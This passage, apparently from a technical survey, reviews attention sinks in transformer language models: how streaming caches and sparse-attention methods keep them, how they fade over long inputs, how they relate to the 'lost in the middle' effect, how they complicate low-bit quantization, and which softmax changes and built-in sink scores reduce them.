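The model with one sink token did about as well as the standard model on seven language benchmarks. For streaming, it needed only that token, but the benefit was small because the standard model reached almost the same perplexity with two ordinary tokens.

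As the first row shows, without any initial tokens the standard model's perplexity rose to 28, while that of the model with a dedicated sink rose to 1,235. Training with a consistent sink token made the model easier to stream but much more dependent on that token. The model with two sink tokens needed both, so neither could serve as a backup for the other.

### Stable text without memory

The model loses the keys and values of any text that leaves the window, so a steady perplexity over 4 million tokens doesn't mean that it remembers them all. Xiao and colleagues tested this with a version of Llama-2-7B adapted to inputs of 32,000 tokens. They asked it for facts that had appeared a set distance earlier in the stream.

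| Distance to the answer | Cache of 2,048 | Cache of 4,096 | Cache of 8,192 | Cache of 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 460 tokens | 85.8% | 84.6% | 81.2% | 77.7% |
| 1,840 tokens | 75.3% | 77.2% | 76.4% | 73.8% |
| 2,300 tokens | 0% | 61.6% | 50.1% | 40.5% |
| 4,600 tokens | 0% | 0% | 62.8% | 46.9% |
| 9,200 tokens | 0% | 0% | 0% | 45.7% |
| 18,400 tokens | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Accuracy fell to zero when the answer lay outside the cache. A larger cache let the model find answers further back, but often made it worse at finding answers that a smaller cache already held. For an answer 2,300 tokens back, accuracy fell from 61.6% to 40.5% as the cache grew from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens.

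Four initial tokens are also too few when the start of the input contains something important. On questions about long stories, Llama-2-7B-chat scored 18.7 when given the first 1,750 and last 1,750 tokens, but only 11.6 when StreamingLLM kept the first four and last 3,496. The score rose to 18.2 when StreamingLLM kept the first 1,750 tokens instead of four. An application that puts its instructions at the start should therefore keep all of them, not just the sink tokens.

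### How current systems keep their sinks

Software developers adopted the method quickly. *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, an August 2025 account by MIT HAN Lab, the group behind StreamingLLM, reports that Intel added the method to its transformer software in October 2023. Hugging Face, which maintains a widely used model library, followed in December, and Nvidia added it to TensorRT-LLM, its software for serving language models, in January 2024. The account also traces the learned sink scores in OpenAI's gpt-oss models to this work.

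Later methods differ in what they discard and how they find the sink. The survey by Su and colleagues describes several that always keep the first tokens, and others that choose which tokens to keep by how much attention each token receives.

| Method | What a head can attend to | How it keeps the sink |
|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | First tokens and a recent window | Fixed position |
| MInference | First tokens and a sparse pattern chosen for each head | Fixed position |
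| DuoAttention | Everything in retrieval heads; first and recent tokens in the others | Fixed position |
| H2O | Tokens that have received the most attention so far | Dynamic |
| MiniMax Sparse Attention | The current block and the highest-scoring earlier blocks | Dynamic |

Many attention heads attend mainly to the sink and to nearby text, so DuoAttention gives them only a short cache, which loses little. It keeps the full cache for the heads that retrieve distant information. MInference keeps the whole cache but skips part of the attention calculation while the model reads the prompt, which makes this stage up to ten times faster.

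Some video generation methods use the same idea. Rolling Forcing and Deep Forcing, both from 2025, keep the first frames in the cache as fixed anchors while they generate videos several minutes long.

Always keeping the same positions in the cache is simple, but it misses the secondary sinks that form later in the text. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* reports that these last for between 2 and 22 layers. StreamingLLM drops them once they leave the window. Its stable perplexity suggests that the models tested in 2023 could tolerate this, but a model that relies more on later sinks might not.

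H2O can keep a sink wherever it forms, because it ranks tokens by their total attention so far. This ranking favours old tokens, which have had more time to accumulate attention. A variant called A2SF therefore gives less weight to attention from earlier steps. Dynamic methods such as H2O also need more computing resources. Su and colleagues point out that these methods can conflict with fast attention software such as FlashAttention, which saves memory by never storing the full table of attention weights.

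*MiniMax Sparse Attention*, from June 2026, avoids this problem with a small trained component that scores all earlier tokens, groups them into blocks of 128, and selects 16 blocks for each query and group of heads. Each head therefore attends to at most 2,048 tokens, even in an input of a million. At that length, the method cuts the attention computation per token by a factor of 28.4. The saving is mainly in computation, because the model still has to store the whole cache in case a later query selects any of its blocks.

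The MiniMax researchers at first forced the selector to include the first block. When they later removed this rule, the selector kept choosing that block, and most test scores changed little. Nearly every query selects the first block, so the software has to split the work on it across many parts of the GPU to avoid a bottleneck.

They also trained a 10-billion-parameter model that always read the first block and a recent window, with the same token budget. It was worse than the model that chose its own blocks at predicting text from tasks such as software engineering. A sink and a recent window are enough for fluent text, but these tasks also depend on information between them.

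### How length strains a sink

Suppose a sink competes with $n$ tokens that all have the same score, and let $s$ be the amount by which the sink's score exceeds theirs. To hold at least 90% of the weight, it needs

$$\frac{e^s}{e^s+n} \ge 0.9, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s \ge \ln(9n)$$

The table shows the lead a sink needs and what happens if the lead stays at 9.1, which is enough for a thousand competitors.

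| Competing tokens | Lead needed for 90% | Weight with a lead of 9.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.1 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 11.4 | 47% |
| 100,000 | 13.7 | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 16.0 | 0.9% |

The lead a sink needs grows slowly with input length, but a sink that can't increase its lead eventually loses nearly all its weight. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) calls this flattening of attention "attention fading", and *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) argues that it is a basic limit of softmax. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that if scores stay within a fixed range, attention must approach an even spread as the input grows. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most $\Delta$, no token in an input of $n$ tokens can receive more than $e^{\Delta}/n$ of the weight. With $\Delta = 10$, this limit is 2.2% at a million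 tokens.

Normalisation limits the length of the vectors that produce the queries and keys, so scores in a trained model have a fixed range. But that range may be well above 16, in which case a sink could still receive most of the attention in a million-token input. The proof shows that every sink must fade eventually, but it doesn't show that this happens at the input lengths people use.

In practice, the tokens competing with a sink don't all have equal scores, which can greatly lower the score the sink needs. If 1,000 of a million tokens score 0 and the rest score −10, the low-scoring tokens together add only as much weight as about 45 tokens scoring 0. The sink then needs a score of 9.15, instead of the 16.0 it would need if all million scored 0. Hayase and Karakida (2026) show in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* that the rate at which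 scores must grow with length to keep attention concentrated depends on how many competitors lie close to the highest score. This explains why earlier analyses found different rates, from $\sqrt{\ln n}$ to $(\ln n)^2$.

Xiao and colleagues found that sinks remain strong at moderate lengths. In Llama-2-7B, they measured how much attention token 4,096 gave to the first token, averaged over 256 texts. The share was often more than half outside the two lowest layers. If all the other tokens had equal scores before the softmax, the first token's score would have to be about 8.3 higher than theirs to receive half the attention. The model was trained at this length, so the result doesn't show what happens with longer inputs.

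The 4-million-token run doesn't show this either, because StreamingLLM's sink never competed with more than about 2,000 tokens at once. MiniMax's method also limits the competition, so its sink needs a lead of only 9.8 over 2,047 other tokens, even in a million-token input. Rizwan and colleagues found no published sink measurements beyond 128,000 tokens for models that attend to their whole input.

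Training on longer texts might make a model form stronger sinks, but the evidence is mixed. Barbero and colleagues found that their small models formed more sinks as training sequences got longer, up to a plateau. Sun and colleagues found that the sink rate in their 7-billion-parameter models stayed between 42% and 46% whether the longest training position was 256, 1,024 or 4,096. When they excluded the first 1,024 or 2,048 positions from the training loss, the sink rate fell to between 1% and 13%.

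These results are compatible if the larger models had already reached the plateau at 256 tokens. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help with short-range prediction by letting a head ignore distant text. Another possible reason is that idle heads need sinks less on long inputs, where thousands of irrelevant values partly cancel. The test texts may also have ended before the positions these models learned to predict, which would make the models' low sink rates hard to interpret.

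### Sinks and the middle of the input

Language models often find information at the start or end of a long input more reliably than information in the middle. Nelson Liu and colleagues described this pattern in 2023 and called it "lost in the middle". They measured how accuracy depended on position, but not how attention to the sink affected accuracy. Their results therefore don't show that the sink causes the pattern, though Sun and colleagues attribute it to the sink in their review of earlier work.

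Within a single head, a sink can't favour one ordinary position over another. The ratio between the weights of a token in the middle and a token at the end is

$$\frac{\alpha_{\text{middle}}}{\alpha_{\text{end}}} = e^{\,s_{\text{middle}} - s_{\text{end}}}$$

A stronger sink lowers the attention weights of any two other tokens by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. Any preference for the end of the input must therefore come from the scores of the tokens themselves.

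A strong sink can still make retrieval harder at every position. If a sink holds 90% of the attention weight against a thousand ordinary tokens, a relevant token needs a logit 11.4 higher than those of the ordinary tokens to take 90% instead. If the sink holds the same share against a million tokens, the gap must be 18.3. A smaller gap would weaken recall generally, but would not by itself make recall dip in the middle of the input.

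The most direct evidence of a link comes from Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. One task was to recall the whole list in any order, and another was to recall up to seven of the most recent items. Models trained on the first task tended to start recalling from the beginning of the list, while those trained on the second did best near the end. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks together did worst in the middle.

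The researchers then used dropout, which sets values to zero at random, to disrupt every attention layer that had a strong first-token sink. Recall of recent items hardly changed. In the GPT-2 models trained on both tasks, the advantage for the start of the list and the dip in the middle both disappeared because recall fell across the whole list. The Llama model lost accuracy only near the start.

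This suggests that sinks, or the layers that contain them, help small models recall the beginning of a list. Dropout also disturbed everything else those layers did, so the result doesn't isolate the sink's effect. But in a separate test, disrupting attention to the first token harmed recall throughout the list, while disrupting attention to other positions harmed it only locally.

Sinks can't be the only cause of the advantage for early items, because a recurrent network, which processes a list one item at a time and isn't a transformer, showed the same advantage. T5, a transformer whose encoder reads in both directions, didn't show it. Salvatore and colleagues attribute much of the effect to left-to-right processing and to what the training task requires, though their lists were far shorter than the inputs on which people usually report the problem. In the tiny models of Rizwan and colleagues,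 sink strength and position bias changed independently.

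## Sinks and low-precision arithmetic

Engineers save memory and time by quantizing models, which means storing numbers or computing with them in fewer bits. Attention sinks make this harder in two ways. A massive activation can force coarse rounding on every number that shares its scale, and rounding errors can also distort the sink's own key and value, which many attention heads rely on. At 8 bits, a separate scale for each token prevents nearly all the damage. At 4 bits, protecting the sink removed about a third of the remaining loss in LLaMA3-8B, even after another method had spread out the outliers. Newer 4-bit formats give each small block of numbers its own scale, which confines the coarse rounding to a few neighbouring values.

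### A worked example

Quantization replaces each number with a whole number of steps. In a simple version, the largest absolute value in a group sets the step size $s$:

$$s = \frac{\max|x|}{2^{b-1}-1}, \qquad \hat{x} = s \cdot \text{round}\!\left(\frac{x}{s}\right)$$

Here $b$ is the number of bits and $\hat{x}$ is the rounded value. With 8 bits, the integers run from −127 to 127. If the largest value in the group is 4, the step is about 0.03 and a value of 1 becomes 1.008. If a massive activation raises the largest value to 1,000, the step is about 7.9, and every value between −3.9 and 3.9 becomes zero. With 4 bits, the integers run only from −7 to 7, so a value of 1 becomes 1.14 even when the largest value is 4.

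Clipping the outlier to 4 instead keeps the small step and preserves the ordinary values, but it almost erases the massive activation. LLaMA2-7B stopped working when Sun and colleagues set its massive activations to zero.

### Which values share a scale

A system can quantize a model's weights, its activations (the vectors that enter each matrix multiplication) and its KV cache. Researchers write W4A8KV4 for 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations and a 4-bit cache. Many methods leave the residual stream at 16 bits, but the quantized activations still include very large values, because the feed-forward network that writes a massive activation has very large inner values too. *PrefixQuant* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports inner values above 1,500 in the second layer of LLaMA2-7B.

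The harm these values do depends on which numbers share their scale.

| Scaling | Numbers that share a scale | What an outlier at the sink harms |
|---|---|---|
| Per-tensor | All values of all tokens | Every token |
| Per-token | All values of one token | Only the sink's own smaller values |
| Per-channel | One dimension across all tokens | Other tokens' values in that dimension |

Per-channel scaling is awkward for activations because a matrix multiplication sums products across channels, and hardware can't easily apply a different scale to each. It is more practical for cached keys, which many systems convert back to 16 bits before use.

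A scale can also be static (fixed in advance from sample texts) or dynamic (recalculated for each input). In *Prefixing Attention Sinks can Mitigate Activation Outliers for Large Language Model Quantization*, Son, Park and colleagues (2024) compared these options with 8-bit weights and activations. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | 16 bits | Per-tensor, static | Per-tensor, dynamic | Per-token, dynamic |
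|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.47 | 9,250 | 8.01 | 5.47 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 6.13 | 9,759 | 23.86 | 6.22 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.25 | 85.51 | 67.86 | 5.30 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 11.45 | 11.73 | 11.20 |
| BLOOM-7B | 11.37 | 11.93 | 11.81 | 11.47 |

Static per-tensor scaling severely degraded both LLaMA models, while per-token scaling barely affected them. So at 8 bits, most of the damage comes from other tokens sharing a scale with the sink. The older OPT and BLOOM designs degraded little under any of the options.

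Per-token scaling doesn't protect the sink itself from rounding error. In the earlier example of an idle head, the sink scores 5 and four ordinary tokens score 0, so the ordinary tokens together get 2.6% of the weight. If rounding lowers the sink's score to 4, their share rises to 6.8%, and the head writes 2.6 times as much irrelevant material to the residual stream. Every later token uses the sink's same cached key, so the error can recur throughout the text. An equal error in one ordinary token's score would only raise that token's weight from 0.7% to 1.8%.

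### From no-ops to outliers

Quantization researchers studied these outliers before the term "attention sink" existed. In June 2023, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, in *Quantizable Transformers* (2023), traced them to heads that need a no-op:

1. Such a head puts most of its attention on tokens with small value vectors.
2. Softmax never gives the other tokens a weight of exactly zero, so getting close to zero requires a large gap between scores.
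3. Normalisation shrinks the vectors that produce the scores, so the previous layer's feed-forward network has to output very large values to create that gap.
4. The weights never reach zero, so training keeps widening the gap and the outliers keep growing.

In the last layers of BERT, more than 97% of outliers occurred at separators, periods and commas. The head linked to the most frequent outlier dimension gave nearly all its attention to those tokens, whose value vectors were small. In an image model, the outliers were mostly at uninformative patches such as background.

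To test the explanation, Bondarenko and colleagues trained models that could produce a no-op without extreme scores. Their first change, clipped softmax, stretches the attention weights slightly and then cuts them off at zero and one:

$$\alpha' = \text{clip}\big((\zeta - \gamma)\,\alpha + \gamma,\; 0,\; 1\big)$$

With $\zeta = 1$ and $\gamma = -0.03$, any weight below about 2.9% becomes exactly zero. The four ordinary tokens in the idle head, at 0.7% each, would contribute nothing. A clipped weight passes back no gradient, so training stops pushing it down. The cutoff has to shrink as inputs get longer, because the average weight in an input of $T$ tokens is $1/T$. In tests with up to 256 tokens, setting $\gamma$ between $-2/T$ and $-4/T$ worked well.

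The second change was a gate, a small learned function that multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1. The researchers trained BERT, a small OPT language model and an image classifier with each design, then quantized weights and activations to 8 bits using static ranges. The table shows perplexity for the two language models, so lower is better for them, while higher is better for the image model.

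| Model | Attention | Before quantization | Largest activation | At 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Standard | 4.49 | 735 | 1,294 |
| BERT | Clipped softmax | 4.39 | 21.5 | 4.52 |
| BERT | Gated | 4.45 | 39.2 | 4.65 |
| OPT-125M | Standard | 15.84 | 340 | 21.18 |
| OPT-125M | Clipped softmax | 16.29 | 63.2 | 37.20 |
| OPT-125M | Gated | 15.55 | 8.7 | 16.02 |
| ViT (images) | Standard | 80.8% | 359 | 69.2% |
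| ViT (images) | Clipped softmax | 80.9% | 73.7 | 79.8% |
| ViT (images) | Gated | 81.0% | 79.8 | 79.8% |

Both changes shrank the outliers in all three models, which is good evidence that no-ops drive the outliers' growth. But clipped softmax made the quantized OPT model worse even though its largest activation fell by four-fifths, and Bondarenko and colleagues couldn't explain why. The gate also helped less in a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, where quantization still raised perplexity from 12.2 to 30 with the gate, compared with 12.1 to 990 without it.

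The third step applies only to the standard design, since models with sandwich normalisation keep their sinks with much smaller activations.

### Keeping the sink at full precision

Clipped softmax and gates change how a model is built, so they don't help much with quantizing an existing model. A simpler option is to leave the sink out of the quantization. *IntactKV* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) runs the original 16-bit model once on the BOS token and saves the token's keys and values. The quantized model then loads these at the start of every input. This works because later text never changes BOS's keys and values. For chat models, the saved part can cover the whole system prompt, the fixed instructions that come before a conversation.

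The table shows perplexity on web text after each of three methods reduced the weights to 3 bits. Activations stayed at 16 bits, so any harm to the sink came from errors in the weights that compute it.

| Weights | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 7.36 | 7.28 | 5.73 |
| Simple rounding | 9.15 | 8.97 | 6.27 |
| Simple rounding + IntactKV | 8.52 | 8.61 | 6.13 |
| GPTQ | 8.59 | 9.58 | 6.33 |
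| GPTQ + IntactKV | 8.30 | 9.27 | 6.28 |
| AWQ | 8.26 | 8.31 | 6.05 |
| AWQ + IntactKV | 8.12 | 8.18 | 6.04 |

With simple rounding, restoring the exact keys and values of one token, the sink, removed 35% of the added perplexity in LLaMA-7B and 21% in LLaMA2-7B. With AWQ, which scales up important weights to protect them from rounding, it removed 16% and 13%. These are large shares for one token, but most of the loss comes from elsewhere. Liu and colleagues also prove that keeping the sink's keys and values exact lowers an upper limit on the error in a head's output, although this doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

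The harm seems to come mainly from computing the sink with a quantized model rather than from storing it in few bits. When Liu and colleagues tested 4-bit activations, they computed the sink's keys and values at full precision, then quantized them, and lost almost no accuracy. Su and Yuan (2025) similarly found in *KVSink* that when they quantized LLaMA2-7B's cache to 4 bits with dynamic per-token scaling, the squared error was about 20 times smaller in the sinks' keys than in other keys, because the sinks' keys have small norms.

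A sink's small key can still make the cache store other tokens' keys less precisely when they share a scale. If ordinary keys have values between 9 and 11 in some channel and the sink's value is close to 0, including the sink makes the range more than five times as wide. Su and Yuan found that leaving sinks out when calculating the range reduced the key error by up to 81% under static per-token scaling and 43% under static per-channel scaling. These figures also leave out the sinks' own errors, so they somewhat overstate the benefit to other tokens.

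Su and Yuan's KVSink also protects sinks beyond the first few tokens. It finds them by checking one known channel for massive activations while the model reads the prompt. Su and Yuan added it to KVQuant, a 2-bit cache method that already protected the first token. When KVSink kept five tokens at 16 bits, the perplexity of LLaMA2-13B fell from 16.26 to 5.10, close to the 16-bit cache's 4.57. In LLaMA3-8B, perplexity fell only from 7.31 to 6.77, compared with 5.75 for the 16-bit cache.

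The size of the improvement in LLaMA2-13B is surprising, because Sun and colleagues had found massive activations only at that model's first token. In the PrefixQuant study, Chen and colleagues also found outliers at other tokens in this model, including "the" and periods. Some newer methods still protect a fixed number of initial tokens. *InnerQ* (2026) does so because searching for the exact sinks takes extra computation.

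### Computing a prefix in advance

IntactKV protects the sink's keys and values but doesn't always stop other tokens from developing massive activations. A prefix that contains every sink the model needs can do both, since the tokens of the actual text then no longer turn into sinks. The system computes the prefix once at full precision and stores it in the cache, so the quantized model never processes the outliers.

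Son and colleagues call their version CushionCache. They build the prefix one token at a time, choosing from the whole vocabulary the token that most reduces the quantization error on a sample text. They stop when another token would cut the error by less than half, and then train the prefix's keys and values directly. In LLaMA3-8B, this lowered the largest activation entering the last layer from 288 to 4.9 and left the median at 0.06. The next table shows the results of repeating their 8-bit test with the prefix in place.

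| Model | 16 bits, no prefix | Per-tensor, static | Per-tensor, dynamic | Per-token, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.47 | 5.98 | 5.69 | 5.37 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 6.13 | 7.41 | 7.30 | 6.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.25 | 5.84 | 5.59 | 5.21 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 11.00 | 10.99 | 10.77 |
| BLOOM-7B | 11.37 | 11.50 | 11.43 | 11.37 |

With a prefix, static per-tensor scaling becomes usable in all five models. Part of the improvement comes from training the prefix to predict text better, since quantized LLaMA2-7B with per-token scaling now beats the original model. But most of the improvement probably doesn't come from training, because the untrained prefix provided about 91% of the accuracy gain in a separate test on LLaMA3-8B.

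The benefit at 8 bits is modest, because per-token scaling already worked well without a prefix. In Son and colleagues' speed test, static per-tensor scaling with the prefix took 48.9 milliseconds per generated token, while per-token scaling without it took 51.8. Finding and training the prefix for LLaMA3-8B took almost 16 hours on four GPUs.

PrefixQuant makes the search much faster by counting which tokens most often become outliers in sample texts. This took 12 seconds for LLaMA2-7B, and the resulting prefix was a period, a line break and BOS. For LLaMA3-8B, the prefix was BOS alone. Many inputs to that model already start with BOS, so the benefit comes from computing this token separately and keeping it out of the other tokens' scales.

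### Rotating the outliers

At 4 bits, even per-token scaling is too coarse for ordinary outliers, which occur in the same channels for most tokens. Older methods such as SmoothQuant shrink these channels and enlarge the matching weights to compensate. *DFRot* (2024) points out that this only moves the outliers from the activations to the weights.

Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *QuaRot*, spread outliers over all channels instead. They multiply each vector by a Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same size and differ only in sign. In four dimensions, for example:

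$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{bmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}8\\0\\0\\0\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}4\\4\\4\\4\end{bmatrix}$$

The multiplication keeps the vector's length at 8 but halves its largest entry. In a vector with 4,096 entries, a single value of 1,000 becomes 4,096 values of about 15.6 in size. QuaRot builds the reverse rotation into the next weight matrix, so without rounding the model's output would stay the same. RMSNorm doesn't interfere, because it only divides a vector by its length. A few rotations, such as those for queries and keys after position encoding, can't be built into the weights, so the model must perform them as it runs.

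With weights, activations and cache all at 4 bits (W4A4KV4), QuaRot raised the perplexity of LLaMA2-7B from 5.47 to 6.10, while SmoothQuant raised it to 83. *SpinQuant* (2024), a related method, trains the rotation matrices to improve the results. Chen and colleagues compared QuaRot and SpinQuant with PrefixQuant, which combines rotation, a prefix and some training. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text at W4A4KV4.

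| Model | 16 bits | QuaRot | SpinQuant | PrefixQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.47 | 6.19 | 5.95 | 5.93 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.88 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 5.24 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 6.14 | 8.41 | 7.36 | 7.26 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 2.85 | 6.82 | – | 4.16 |

SpinQuant and PrefixQuant have similar perplexities, though SpinQuant had the advantage of training on text from the same Wikipedia collection as the perplexity test. On the MMLU knowledge test, LLaMA3-8B scored 62% at 16 bits, 56% with PrefixQuant, 52% with SpinQuant and 34% with QuaRot. Perplexity alone would therefore underestimate how much low precision harms these models.

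Rotation helps less with sinks because it preserves each vector's length, so it evens out values within a token but not between tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest inner value at the most extreme token was 4,161 times that of a typical token. Rotation reduced the ratio to 461, and adding a prefix reduced it to 2.4.

Before rotation, two of 2,048 tokens produced 94.7% of the squared error in one layer's output, even with a separate scale for each token. That share overstates their effect on predictions, because squared error weights large values heavily and normalisation later shrinks the sinks' vectors.

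Perplexity is a better measure of how much the sinks matter. Adding IntactKV to QuaRot lowered the perplexity of LLaMA3-8B from 8.21 to 7.54, which removed a third of the increase caused by quantization. CushionCache lowered it to 7.41. In a simpler 4-bit version of the model, without QuaRot's more careful rounding of weights, Chen and colleagues found that a prefix lowered perplexity from 11.70 to 7.53. They attribute part of this larger gain to good scales being easier to find once the outliers are gone.

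But a prefix can't replace rotation. When Son and colleagues added CushionCache to a 4-bit LLaMA3-8B that used SmoothQuant instead of rotation, perplexity fell from 130 to 29, still far above the original model's 6.13.

### Block-scaled 4-bit formats

Recent chips support 4-bit formats with a separate scale for each small block of numbers. *SharQ* (2026) describes the two main ones. MXFP4 uses blocks of 32 values and restricts each scale to a power of two. NVFP4, which Nvidia introduced with its Blackwell chips, uses blocks of 16 and allows finer scales. Including the scales, MXFP4 takes 4.25 bits per value and NVFP4 takes 4.5.

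Both formats store each value as a 4-bit floating-point number. Before scaling, this number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with either sign. If a block contains a massive activation of 1,000, NVFP4 scales it to 6, and the smallest non-zero magnitude the block can represent is about 83, so the other 15 values round to zero if they are of ordinary size. But each token has its own blocks, so two massive activations in a vector of 4,096 entries can erase at most 30 other values, all belonging to the same token.

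*Four Over Six* (2025) therefore argues that these formats represent outliers with almost no error, and that most of the error comes from values just below a block's maximum, where the representable values jump from 4 to 6. In its experiments, simple 4-bit rounding lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average score on four question-answering and reasoning tests from 75.0% to 72.0%.

The claim fits NVFP4 better than MXFP4. MXFP4's scales are powers of two, so it can store 1,000 only as 768 or 1,024, depending on the scale. *Block Rotation is All You Need for MXFP4 Quantization* (2025) reports that the error on an outlier can reach five times the largest error in a block without outliers. It also finds that the rotations that help with 4-bit integers reduce accuracy in MXFP4, probably because they spread an outlier from one block to all blocks.

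*Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (Egiazarian and Panferov, 2025) proves that NVFP4's small blocks cancel the benefit of traditional methods for handling outliers. The paper's own method rotates values only within blocks.

Outliers still matter in these formats, but many of them have little to do with sinks. *Unleashing Low-Bit Inference on Ascend NPUs* (2026) identifies input-dependent outliers as the main challenge for 4-bit inference, and finds that NVFP4 handles them best because it uses small blocks and an additional scale for the whole tensor. *MpFA* (2026) finds that outliers in the queries and keys for NVFP4 attention stay in the same channels across many tokens. Subtracting each channel's average removes much of this pattern, but protecting the first token would not.

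Sinks are therefore unlikely to be the main limit on accuracy in NVFP4, although none of these results come from comparing protected and unprotected sinks. *SoloQ* (2026) made that comparison for the cache of diffusion language models. With 4-bit weights and activations, keeping the sink's keys and values at full precision made little difference when the rest of the cache used 4 bits, but it helped when the rest used 2 bits. Left-to-right models may depend more on a single sink than diffusion models do, and the test protected only the stored keys and values, not the calculations that produce them.

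## Built-in sinks and changes to softmax

Heads use the first token as a sink because softmax makes their attention weights sum to 1. Designers can add a built-in sink to take the unused attention, or replace softmax with a function that doesn't force the weights to sum to 1. Built-in sinks barely reduce accuracy, and OpenAI's gpt-oss models have them. In several large models with built-in sinks, however, the first token still attracts attention as well. Two softmax replacements, sigmoid attention and Softpick, removed nearly all sinks, but the largest models trained with them predicted text worse than softmax models of the same size.

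### Adding 1 to the denominator

In July 2023, Miller (2023), in *Attention Is Off By One*, proposed a small change to softmax, now usually called softmax-1:

$$\text{softmax}_1(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Since $e^0 = 1$, the extra term works like an invisible token that always scores 0 and has a value vector of zero. If a head gives four irrelevant tokens a score of −5 each, ordinary softmax still gives each token 25% of the attention, because only the differences between scores matter. Under softmax-1, their exponentials add up to 0.027, so the four tokens together get 0.027/1.027, or about 2.6%, of the attention, and the rest adds nothing to the head's output.

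To do nothing, a head now has to push its scores well below zero. Four tokens that each score 0 would still receive 80% of the attention, but at −5 each they would receive only 2.6%. Long inputs remain a problem. A thousand tokens that each score −5 would receive 87%, and their scores would have to fall to about −10.5 to bring their share down to 2.6%.

Miller's post was an opinion piece with no experiments. In it, he predicted that the change would also remove the huge activations that make models hard to quantize. Kaul and colleagues tested the prediction in 2024. In a GPT-2-style model with 130 million parameters, softmax-1 cut the first token's share of all attention from 46% to 4%, but many large activations remained.

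They traced the remaining ones to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales the updates to each weight separately. Their alternative, OrthoAdam, rotates the gradients with a fixed random matrix, calculates the update in the rotated coordinates, then rotates the update back. This makes it harder for a few channels to keep receiving unusually large updates. The table shows longer runs of the 130-million-parameter model. Kurtosis measures how much a few extreme values dominate, and is about 3 for normally distributed values.

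| Attention | Optimiser | Perplexity | First token gets the highest weight | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Adam | 22.9 | 53% | 515 | 142 |
| Softmax-1 | Adam | 22.7 | 2% | 175 | 144 |
| Softmax | OrthoAdam | 23.1 | 42% | 446 | 20 |
| Softmax-1 | OrthoAdam | 22.8 | 2% | 10 | 7 |

Softmax-1 alone removed the sink but left the other tokens' outliers, while OrthoAdam alone did roughly the reverse. Only using both brought kurtosis close to normal for every token.

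The paper's best-known figures come from a 1.4-billion-parameter model with both changes. First-token attention fell from 65% to 3.3% and first-token kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1, while perplexity barely changed. The abstract describes the attention figures as the proportion of attention on the first token, but in the results table they are how often that token received the highest weight.

The kurtosis result also depended on a third change, giving each normalisation layer a single learned scale instead of one per channel. In a shorter run with Llama's usual per-channel scales, kurtosis stayed at 381 despite softmax-1 and OrthoAdam. With all three changes, quantizing the 1.4-billion-parameter model's weights to 4 bits by simple rounding raised its perplexity from 13.3 to 13.6, while the standard model's rose from 13.4 to 3,578.

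In other tests, softmax-1 weakened the sink but did not remove it. For *Softpick*, Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025) trained 340-million-parameter models for 10,000 steps and measured a sink rate of 35% with softmax and 16% with softmax-1, at a threshold of 0.3. These runs were short, so longer training might have widened the gap. According to Gu and colleagues, Xiao's team also tried softmax-1 and found that sinks could still form on other tokens near the start.

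### A learned score for each head

OpenAI's gpt-oss models replace the fixed 1 with a number that each head learns. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* gives the formula, which in the notation used here is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

where $b$ is the head's learned sink score. Setting $b = 0$ gives softmax-1. With $b = 5$, the learned score takes the place of the sink from the first worked example. Four ordinary tokens that score 0 share 2.6% of the attention, so the head no longer has to push their scores below zero.

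Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash also has a learned sink score. Both it and gpt-oss use sliding-window attention in many of their layers. A built-in sink is especially useful in those layers because the first token soon drops out of a short window, while a score stored in the model's weights is always available.

The learned score doesn't always replace the first token as the sink. In the short runs by Zuhri and colleagues, it lowered the sink rate from 35% to 9%. Researchers disagree about whether the gpt-oss models still have first-token sinks, as described earlier. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* reports that the first token can still receive substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, a 2026 model with the same kind of score.

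*MiniMax Sparse Attention* reports a test of a learned sink score in every head of a pilot model with 10 billion parameters, about 1.5 billion of which are active for any one token. In some heads, the new score absorbed most of the unused attention. In several others it absorbed little, and the first token remained the sink. Perplexity did not consistently improve on tasks for AI agents, such as software engineering. The MiniMax researchers left the learned score out of their final design because it added parameters and complexity without fully replacing the old sink.

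One possible reason for the leftover sinks is that $b$ is the same for every token a head processes. The first token's score depends on the query, so a head can make some tokens attend to it and not others. With a constant $b$, a head can only make this distinction by raising or lowering the scores of all the real tokens. Another possible reason is the constant signal that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proposed for gpt-oss. The MiniMax test doesn't show whether either matters.

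### Learned keys and values

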